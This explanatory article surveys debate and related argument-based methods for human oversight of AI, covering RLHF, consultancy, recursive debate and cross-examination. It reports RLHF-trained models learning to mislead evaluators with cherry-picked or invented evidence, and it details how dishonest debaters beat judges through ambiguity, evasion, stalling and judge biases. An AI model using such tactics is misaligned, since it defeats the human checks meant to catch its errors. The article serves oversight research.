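# Debate and argument-based oversight: can human judges reliably score arguments built by AI?

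## Why score arguments when the answer itself cannot be checked

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue against each other about a question, and a judge, usually a person, picks the winner. The judge has to decide which side the arguments support, but does not need to know the answer or be able to work it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It now belongs to a family of methods in which people score arguments about an answer instead of the answer itself. Some of these use a single critic, an AI system that argues that a proposed answer is wrong. Others use an argument tree, in which an AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims that together should establish it, and the judge looks at a few of them.

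The reason to score arguments is that developers train AI systems on human judgments, and those judgments get worse as the work gets harder to check.

### How human judgments train AI systems

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers show people a model's outputs and record which ones those people approve of. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those approvals, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Correctness affects this training only to the extent that the people giving approvals can recognise it.

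People can often check an answer they could not have produced. Hardly anyone could specify how a robot should move its joints to do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has done one, and that judgment is enough to train the robot. Code is harder to check. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a still harder case, in which an AI agent hands over a finished study in quantitative social science. The agent has made dozens of choices along the way. It may have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and written up the most surprising one, and the write-up may give no hint of this. Even an expert would struggle to judge the study directly.

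Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of training models on human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and the researchers, who knew the right answers, compared the evaluators' verdicts before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also judged less accurately, and under one reward model the share of wrong answers they accepted on the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence because this won approval. The models were small and the evaluators hurried, so we can infer little from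 the size of the effect about a current system with patient reviewers, but the direction is what one would expect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue more generally that training for human approval concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Researchers call the problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from 2016, concerns how to make good use of limited human oversight. A reviewer with one afternoon to check ten thousand easy outputs has only the 2016 problem. Debate is mainly aimed at the 2022 problem. Like most proposals in the field, it tries to reduce a hard question to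 easier ones that people judge well.

Argument-based oversight remains largely a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The closest thing Li and colleagues mention is a system for large-scale training in mathematical reasoning, in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique.

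### Debate, consultancy and direct judging

In the original version of debate, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Debate is mainly used for training, and afterwards the system can give its answer without a debate.

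Irving and colleagues let each debater choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. They consider this a safety feature because no system earns its reward by defending something it knows to be false. Experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one instead, because they want to know whether a judge can tell which is right.

To test whether debate helps, researchers can compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. Experimenters typically assign the wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) intend this even split to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it makes consultancy easy to beat.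 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept what a single chatbot says is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

Direct judging, in which the judge answers the question without arguments from AI systems, is the baseline to look for in any report of success. If debate beats consultancy but does no better than direct judging, the judge would have done as well without the arguments. This can happen. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but clearly beat direct judging only where the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see.

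### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a simple question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't tell whether that is the best answer, because there may be a better place and the judge can't check them all. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would give him the win. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of the passport, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali the better choice again unless Alice can find a flaw in his reply.

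The judge would have felt sure after Bob's first move, and sure of the opposite after Alice's reply. The debate therefore continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge already feels sure.

The debaters in this exchange follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration, so Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers never come up. A debater who leaves that line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If the judge can compare two destinations, any second-best opening gives Bob the chance to name something better. Since Alice can't switch later, her only safe course is to start with the best place she knows.

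A debate transcript follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and it is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters chose their strongest moves. "AI Safety via Debate" compares this to Go. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and learn something about the opening from the result. Complexity theory has a formal version of this point. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far beyond what that judge could check alone.

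### A first demonstration with handwritten digits

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image that the judge could not see. One player committed to the true digit and the other to a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels of the pen strokes, three each, and the judge chose between the two digits based on those six pixels. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to name digits from six randomly chosen stroke pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

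The rules were hard on the honest player. The experimenters played out all nine possible false digits for each image, and the liar won the image if any of the nine succeeded. Having to commit to a digit in advance limited the liar. In another version, the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, and the six-pixel figure fell to 74.4%.

Since the judge was a program, the experiment could not show whether people can do the same. The program had no prior opinions about the image and no sentences to misunderstand. The liar could reveal misleading pixels but could not invent any. The players had more information than the judge, which is only a stand-in for the advantage in reasoning that worries people about advanced AI. The players were also not trained. A search procedure with full access to the judge tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so the result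 does not show whether training would produce debaters this good.

The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9, with 5s passing as 8s and 4s as 9s. The search had found a weakness in the judge. The paper attributes it to the rule that players could reveal only ink, which left an honest player no way to point at the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

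### Six premises

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to defend before relying on debate training. Its assumptions include good human input, the absence of false arguments too complicated to refute, and some guarantee that the systems have explored their best strategies. In slightly more detail, the case for debate has six premises.

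1. The judge can assess a small enough step. Debate shrinks a question, but somebody has to settle what is left. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference, full of terms the judge has never met. The judge may still be able to see that the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept. The authors expect this example to make readers uneasy, and reasonably so, since a step can look logical and hide its flaw inside a word.

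2. The claims have a fixed meaning. A debater who can reinterpret an earlier statement whenever it comes under attack need never lose. The digit experiment contains a miniature of this in the fall from 88.9% to 74.4% once the liar no longer had to commit. In experiments with human debaters, AISI notes, dishonest players could win through ambiguous language.

3. The opponent can find a flaw in a false case. This depends on how the case hangs together, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two-thirds of the published papers on it support it, where a simple majority would do. If there is in truth no majority, she has misreported at least a sixth of the papers, all of them among the two-thirds she counted. Bob can check one of those at random and catch her one time in four. But suppose she claims 50 papers out of 99. Now a single false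 entry is enough to overturn the result, and Bob may have to check all 50.

4. Showing a flaw is easier than hiding it. Bob may know exactly where Alice went wrong and still fail to make the judge see it. The central claim of the 2018 paper is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and its authors say plainly that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Their own support for it was informal. They built a website on which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found lying extremely difficult. If Alice truthfully points to the cat's green eye, Bob has to call it a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it.

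5. The judge's errors do not favour the false side. A judge who errs at random still rewards honesty on average. One who errs in a pattern gives a dishonest debater something to aim at. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a false opening that suits the judge's prejudices may survive any rebuttal. AI judges have patterns of their own. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a critic free to write at length soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was partial to long critiques.

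6. Training finds the winning strategies. The other five premises say at most that honest play would win if both sides played well. Training might never get there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to expose lies for want of practice, and then lose to whichever of them starts lying again. Buhl and colleagues add that a system might avoid trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them. The most recent evidence is mildly encouraging, in that a critic kept an AI judge's verdicts on mathematics problems accurate for much longer into training, provided the critiques were short.

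The sixth premise matters to someone who wants to run a single debate about one answer, as well as to developers, because the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only when the debaters have already trained to convergence.

Some of these premises fail more noticeably than others. If the remaining step is too hard for the judges, they will tend to hesitate and contradict one another, so whoever runs the debates may notice. But if the judges share a bias, the verdicts may look excellent despite it.

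### Judges who agree and judges who are right

People may call a score reliable because different judges give the same verdict on the same argument (agreement), or because the verdicts match the ground truth, which experimenters know and the judges don't (accuracy). On a yes-or-no question, high accuracy ensures high agreement, since two judges who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases. High agreement doesn't ensure accuracy, because two judges can give the same wrong answer every time.

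The programming half of the study by Wen and colleagues shows how this happens. The evaluators, students with Python experience, often checked a program by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided large or complicated inputs. A program that breaks only on large inputs would pass all such tests, so ten conscientious evaluators could all approve it. After RLHF, the model produced partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators devised.

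Evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, but with the actual correctness of the programs at only 0.49. If correctness had been the only reason their verdicts agreed, two evaluators' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.24, the square of 0.49. The rest of the correlation came from something else they had in common, and similar testing habits are an obvious candidate.

Experts can agree confidently and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. A panel of them would have endorsed it confidently and almost unanimously. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. When nobody can check the answer, there is no such experiment to correct a panel's mistake.

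Agreement is still worth measuring because it is easy to measure and requires no ground truth. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust a set of verdicts, though high agreement is a much weaker reason to trust them.

### The question before AI

Philosophers call the judge's predicament the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice therefore seldom has what Goldman calls direct justification, which comes from seeing for oneself that the premises hold and support the conclusion. Justification can also be indirect. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because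 skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression through polish alone. Debate between AI systems can be seen as an attempt to recover direct justification by narrowing the dispute until the judge can see the last step unaided. A judge who merely rewards the side that always has a reply is relying on indirect justification again, with debaters who have had a great deal of practice at replying. Goldman also doubted that counting experts helps much, since followers who believe whatever a guru says add nothing to the guru's word, and neither does the fourth person to repeat a rumour add anything to the rumour. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but rejects as a general principle the claim that opinions which depend on one another carry no extra weight.

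*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who hears from parties with a stake in the outcome. The parties supply verifiable information, so they can leave things out but cannot make things up. A shrewd decision-maker who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need them to compete at all. For one who is naive or badly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for knowledge and shrewdness when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica explain, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. A zero-sum debate between opposite answers meets that condition by design, but it does not make the information verifiable. The pixels in the digit experiment were verifiable, and a phone call would settle the passport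 service question, but a debater can simply assert a premise deep in a technical argument. Vaccari (2023) considers two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests and finds that a decision-maker can safely rely on them if the consequences of misreporting are severe enough to deter it. In a debate, the deterrent is the risk that the opponent exposes a false statement and the judge understands the exposure. That risk may be small when the judge is out of their depth.

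## Choosing the form of the argument

Anyone who sets up argument-based oversight has to decide who speaks, in what order, and how much of the argument the judge reads. In the simplest form, an AI system gives an answer and a critic objects once. In the most elaborate, a claim rests on thousands of smaller claims. In theory, the elaborate forms can settle harder questions, but they require more of the debaters, and their guarantees hold only if the debaters can meet those requirements.

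### An answer and a critique

An AI system answers the question, a critic responds once, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. Suppose a firm asks whether it may leave a 300-page supply contract in March, and the system says yes. The critic replies that clause 9 requires six months' notice. The judge can then look up clause 9 and decide, without searching 300 pages for the relevant clause.

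The critic only has to find a mistake, not supply the right answer. Kenton and colleagues found that AI systems seem to learn to find mistakes much more easily than they learn to convince a judge of the true solution.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of debate in which the critic could also agree with the answer. The questions were programming problems and logic puzzles, and the judge, a weaker AI model, could see everything the critic saw. They compared this version with consultancy for five pairings of debater and judge. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

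In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and it seems to have made the judge less careful. In one of these pairings, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the rest of those reached with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing, on questions with known answers, whether the critic beats the judge working alone and whether the judge still checks what the critic says.

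### Adding a rebuttal

Critics make mistakes too. In the contract example, the first system might reply that clause 22 waives the notice period if the supplier raises its prices, which it did in January. The judge reads all three statements and decides whether the objection still holds. Without the rebuttal, a judge who didn't find clause 22 alone would wrongly reject a correct answer.

Rebuttals take time to read, and in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues they changed hardly any verdicts. They also let the debater who speaks last exaggerate without fear of a reply. One remedy is to have both sides write at the same time, so that neither sees the other's statement until the next round.

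### Two debaters with assigned sides

This is the original version of debate, except that the organiser assigns each debater an answer to defend. The judge only has to decide which of the two answers has better support, rather than whether one answer is right.

That task is easier, but it is useful only if one of the two answers is right. Experimenters can make sure of this, but in practice both answers might be wrong. One debater might argue that the firm can leave the contract in March and the other that it can leave in June, when it can't leave before next year. The judge would then pick whichever wrong answer was argued better. This can't happen with a clear yes-or-no question.

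Assigning sides also forces one system to argue for something it may know to be false, which the original proposal was meant to avoid. But it means the judge always hears a case against each answer. If two copies of the same model chose their own answers, they might both choose the same wrong one and have nothing to debate.

### Recursive debate

In all the forms so far, the judge reads everything the debaters write. A recursive debate avoids this by following a single disagreement. Alice states a claim and the smaller claims that together establish it. Bob picks the one he disputes. Alice breaks that one down, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge checks at each step that the smaller claims would establish the larger one, and then decides whether the last claim is true.

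Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She has to state how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to check the addition and test that number.

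Most arguments split less neatly, but following one disputed path can still save the judge a lot of time. If a claim rests on five smaller claims, each of which rests on five more, and so on for six levels, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 claims at the bottom. A judge who spent a minute on each would need about 260 hours. Following one disputed path takes six judgments, one per level, if the check on the final claim is counted as part of the sixth.

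The saving depends on Bob picking a faulty branch every time. Suppose Alice's main claim is false because of a single false claim at the bottom of the tree. If Bob picks at random, he has a one-in-five chance of staying on the right path at each level, so his chance of reaching the flaw is one in 15,625. The organiser would need thousands of debates to have a good chance of catching Alice, and might as well check the whole tree.

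Picking at random works much better when each claim has more support than it needs, as with Alice's two-thirds of the published papers. Suppose that any three of the five smaller claims would be enough to establish the larger one, and that Alice says all five are true. If the larger claim is false, at least three of the five must be false, so Bob picks a false one at least 60% of the time. He then has nearly a 5% chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom (0.6⁶), and 63 debates would catch Alice with 95% probability. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that, for a given tree, a method that can only ask people for verdicts, without knowing how they reach them, can't get by with substantially fewer judgments.

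If Bob chooses a branch badly, this helps Alice only if she has made a false claim. If she is right and has broken her claim down correctly, every branch is true and it doesn't matter which one he picks. So when Bob wins, the judge has seen a particular claim fail, but when Alice wins, the judge knows only that the branches Bob chose held up.

### An argument tree with no opponent

Judges can also check the whole tree piece by piece, once it is written out. Each judge reads one claim and the support directly beneath it, and decides whether the support is good enough. Many judges can share the work, and nobody has to trust an opponent's choice of branch. But somebody has to combine the verdicts, and the judges must either check every step or check a sample and risk missing a flaw.

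Ought (2020), a research organisation, tried this with people and film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert, made a true or false claim about it, and built a small tree of supporting claims and quotations. Other participants, who hadn't seen the review, each judged single steps. If they found any step too weak, the whole claim counted as false. Without a tree, participants guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims (39%). With two-level trees, the combined verdicts were right on 34 of 49 (69%).

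That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off for a weak step after seeing the results. The same kind of fitting raised accuracy without a tree to 55%, and the two-level trees scored 55–59% with other cut-offs. The trees also took a lot of work to judge. Participants made 1,552 judgments, about 32 per tree, to check claims about reviews that one person could have read in a few minutes.

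A second expert in the experiment could oppose the argument by attaching quotations that undermined a step, but couldn't add any explanation. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The tree showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. Nothing in it showed that the reviewer was glad *because of the politics*, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. An opponent could have pointed out this gap in one written sentence, but not with a quotation. Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got through under one cut-off.

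Later designs give opposing arguments a fuller role. In *ART* (2026), AI models write both supporting and attacking arguments into the tree, and a separate AI judge settles the conflicts between them.

### The comparison with complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Theorists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the problems that an efficient procedure can solve. NP contains the problems, such as large sudokus, for which an efficient procedure can check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take far longer.

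PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Reasonable again means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. There are far too many possible games to store, but a computer can explore them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

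Irving and colleagues match these classes to forms of argument by replacing the judge with an efficient procedure, *H*, which reads a question *q* and any arguments and returns yes or no. With no arguments, the judge computes *H(q)* and can settle problems in P. If one system supplies a solution *x*, the answer is yes when

∃*x* *H(q, x)*,

which means that there is some *x* that the judge accepts. This gives NP. If a critic then makes an objection *y*, the answer is yes when

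∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*,

which means that there is some *x* that the judge accepts whatever the critic says. A rebuttal adds another "there is", a reply to the rebuttal adds another "whatever", and so on. Theorists believe that each extra turn allows the judge to settle some further problems. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. This is because every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a question about who wins such a game: is there a move for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a move for Alice, and so on to the end?

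The result has little bearing on human judges. For any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a judging procedure that makes debate work, but we can't choose how people judge. The chosen procedure also makes no mistakes, whereas a person who is right 95% of the time at each of six steps will get all six right only 74% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. The debaters in the theorem also play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the results as "analogies only", but the results give them hope that a judge's limitations needn't limit what an AI system trained by debate can learn.

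### Reducing the work for the honest side

Without unlimited computing power, an honest Bob could lose because he can't do the computation. He has to count the primes himself to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. This is easy for numbers below a million. For all the numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, which no computer could finish.

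*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. Each debate starts with a procedure for answering the question, written as a series of *T* steps, some of which require a human judgment. One debater, Alice, runs the procedure and reports its state at the halfway point. The other, Bob, disputes either the first half or the second. Alice then reports the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until one step is left for the judge to check. For a million steps, this takes about twenty rounds.

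The honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than running the procedure, an amount proportional to *T* log *T*, and it still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for judgments on which people disagree. In their example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob challenges her, the organiser asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

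The number of people needed grows with the square of how sensitive the review's conclusion is to small shifts in such judgments, but not with the length of the review. Even if the conclusion shifts no more than the judgments do, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers on the disputed point. The theorem describes how the requirement grows and shouldn't be used to plan a budget.

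It also applies only where people could have checked a written record of the whole procedure, given enough time. Debate saves them that time, but it doesn't help with a conclusion that an AI system reached in a way nobody could follow. The debaters must be able to predict human judgments accurately, and the paper leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. Alice may also offer an argument whose flaw Bob can't find, a problem that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses.

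### How much of a debate the judge must inspect

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits the judge has to inspect in the question and the transcript. Their main result is that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, they put it at around 20. It can't be much lower if every bit of the question can affect the answer.

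The debaters reduce the number of bits the judge must read by doing most of the judge's work. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If there are a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step Bob chose and three more to check it (its two inputs and its output), for a total of 23. If there are a trillion steps, the total is 43.

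The number of bits a judge reads is a poor measure of human effort. Checking even one step of a legal argument requires knowing what its terms mean, and Ought's participants made mistakes on single steps about film reviews. The theorem also again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need so little inspection is still untested. But it suggests that reading time need not be the main obstacle, provided that Bob can find the step the judge should check.

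### When the debate is too short

A debate can mislead a judge even if nobody lies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a game in which two debaters know all the facts and each reveals one per round. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly after each fact, but stops the debate after *N* rounds. An honest debater can reveal everything the judge needs to reach the right answer if it depends on at most *N* facts, but if it depends on *N* + 1, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

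Suppose a contract is valid only if it meets eleven independent conditions, and only 1% of contracts meet any given one. This contract meets all eleven. In a ten-round debate, the honest debater shows that it meets ten of them, while the opponent talks about irrelevant facts. The judge hasn't heard whether it meets the eleventh, so they put the chance that the contract is valid at 1%.

The judge in this model reasons well about the facts but doesn't consider why the debaters chose them. A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent never named a condition the contract failed, despite having ten chances to do so.

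On some questions, the judge keeps changing sides. If the answer depends on whether the number of facts of a certain kind is odd or even, each new fact reverses the answer. The judge may feel confident every time, and whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater can also stall until the judge runs out of patience by raising problems that take one turn to state and several to answer.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the order of speaking changes the result. If it changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. This check would catch the problem with the odd-or-even question but not the one with the contract, because there the opponent wins whoever speaks first, and both debates would give the same wrong verdict.

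Short debates do better when each fact bears on the answer independently, as the pros and cons of a car roughly do. The order of speaking then makes no difference. If the debaters lead with their strongest points, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side can no longer catch up. Any remaining error comes from an imbalance between the points each side had no time to make.

### Matching the form to the question

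A single critique is the natural place to start when a judge has ten minutes and one mistake would make the answer wrong. It takes little time to read, and a good critic searches for the mistake so the judge doesn't have to. A rebuttal is worth the extra reading if the judge keeps rejecting answers that turn out to be right, since that suggests the critic is raising objections whose flaws the judge can't spot alone.

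Assigning each debater a side works well when there are two possible answers, one of them must be right, and the whole case is short enough to read. It works poorly when the list of possible answers is open, or when the case depends on more facts than the debaters have time to present. Running the debate in both orders doubles the work, but is probably worth it before an important decision.

When a case is too long to read, recursive debate saves the judge by far the most work, as long as the argument can be broken into parts and the opponent can find the bad one. An organiser can test the opponent by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many it finds. If it misses most of them, Alice's victories are very weak evidence that her arguments are sound, even if the final step looked clear to the judge.

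An argument tree without an opponent makes the most sense when there are plenty of judges and no opponent good enough to rely on. Judges can reasonably check only a sample of the tree if each claim has more support than it needs. If a single false claim would overturn the conclusion, they have to check everything, and they should at least let someone write a sentence about what the tree leaves out.

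## Fixing what the claims mean

At the end of a recursive debate, the judge settles one small claim and assumes it still means what it meant when the debater first relied on it. If the debater can change the meaning during the debate, the judge may be right about the small claim and still pick the wrong answer. A team at OpenAI found in late 2019 that this happens easily when people debate, and proposed cross-examination as a remedy.

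### Human debates about physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The debaters, mostly team members and contractors, stood in for AI systems that know more than their judge. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team hoped that a scheme that got good answers from human experts would also get them from an AI system.

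The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody could find a convincing explanation for the behavior shown in videos.

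At first, debaters wrote free text in statements of up to 350 characters, or two or three sentences. The first judges were online workers, who rushed. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Later it accepted only judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The reports mostly describe how debates went wrong, and don't measure how often.

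### From evasion to ambiguity

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides tended to repeat their most persuasive points. Dishonest debaters also benefited from being the ones who broke the problem down, because a misleading breakdown could lead to the wrong answer even if every claim in it was true.

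The team responded with a fixed format. Both debaters write at the same time, and each must present a case made up of a main claim and two to four supporting claims, all within 250 characters. Each must then object to parts of the other's case, and the other concedes or contests each objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

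This format also had loopholes, and Barnes and Christiano list later fixes in *Debate update*. Debaters may dispute whether the supporting claims, taken together, favour the answer, so they can challenge a set of claims that are true but misleading. A debater also gives up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. Without that penalty, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never end.

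Recursion made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but wording now mattered more. Each round drops most of the surrounding text, and 250 characters are too few to define an unfamiliar concept. Dishonest debaters could win by waiting to see which claim was attacked, then choosing whichever meaning made it true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Judges can't simply penalise ambiguity, because the 250-character limit makes honest debaters ambiguous too.

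### A false argument that survives either challenge

One of the debates concerned an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. If the tub is full to the brim and the iceberg cracks, so that water replaces the air, the tub doesn't overflow. This is because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the iceberg weighs practically the same without the air.

Say the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms, so it displaces 90 litres of water. At first, 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of air are below the waterline. Once the air has gone, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline, so it still displaces 90 litres.

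Alice says the tub overflows. In the first round, the judge reads her argument that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water, so water spills over. Bob has to choose a step to dispute.

Suppose he disputes that the displacement increases. In the second round, the judge reads Alice's defence that 70 litres of ice were under water before and 90 litres are now. This is correct, so Alice wins.

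Suppose he instead disputes that more displacement would make water spill over. The judge then reads that an object's displacement is the space it takes up below the waterline, and that a full tub has no room for more. This is also correct, so Alice wins again.

Alice can defend one step by taking "the iceberg's displacement" to mean only the submerged ice. That does increase, but the extra 20 litres of ice just replace the lost air, so nothing spills. She can defend the other step by taking it to mean the submerged ice and air together. An increase in that would make water spill, but there is no increase. No single meaning makes both steps true, but the judge never notices because Bob can dispute only one step, so Alice has to defend only one.

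Bob could try to explain that Alice's opening argument needed the total displacement to rise, and that she has switched to defending a rise in the ice's share of it. In the experiments this worked only some of the time, since it is a lot for a judge to follow in a few lines.

Bob could also ask Alice what she means before he chooses a step. That would be enough if the phrase had only two meanings, but Barnes and colleagues list several more. It could refer to a volume or to the effect of a weight, and to displaced water or displaced air. Even "weight" has two reasonable meanings here, which differ slightly because air also buoys the iceberg up. If the judge runs out of reading time before Bob has ruled out all but one meaning, Alice can still choose among those that remain. The team expected this problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

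### Cross-examination

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. Here he would use the copy from just after she wrote her opening argument. Before disputing anything, he would ask whether "its displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters.

The copy has no access to anything that came later in the debate, so it can't choose its answer to suit the step Bob will dispute. If it answers "only the ice", Bob disputes the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", he disputes the claim that the displacement increases. If Alice then switches to the other meaning, Bob quotes the copy's answer. Even a judge who knows nothing about buoyancy can see that Alice has given two different answers to the same question, and can rule against her for it.

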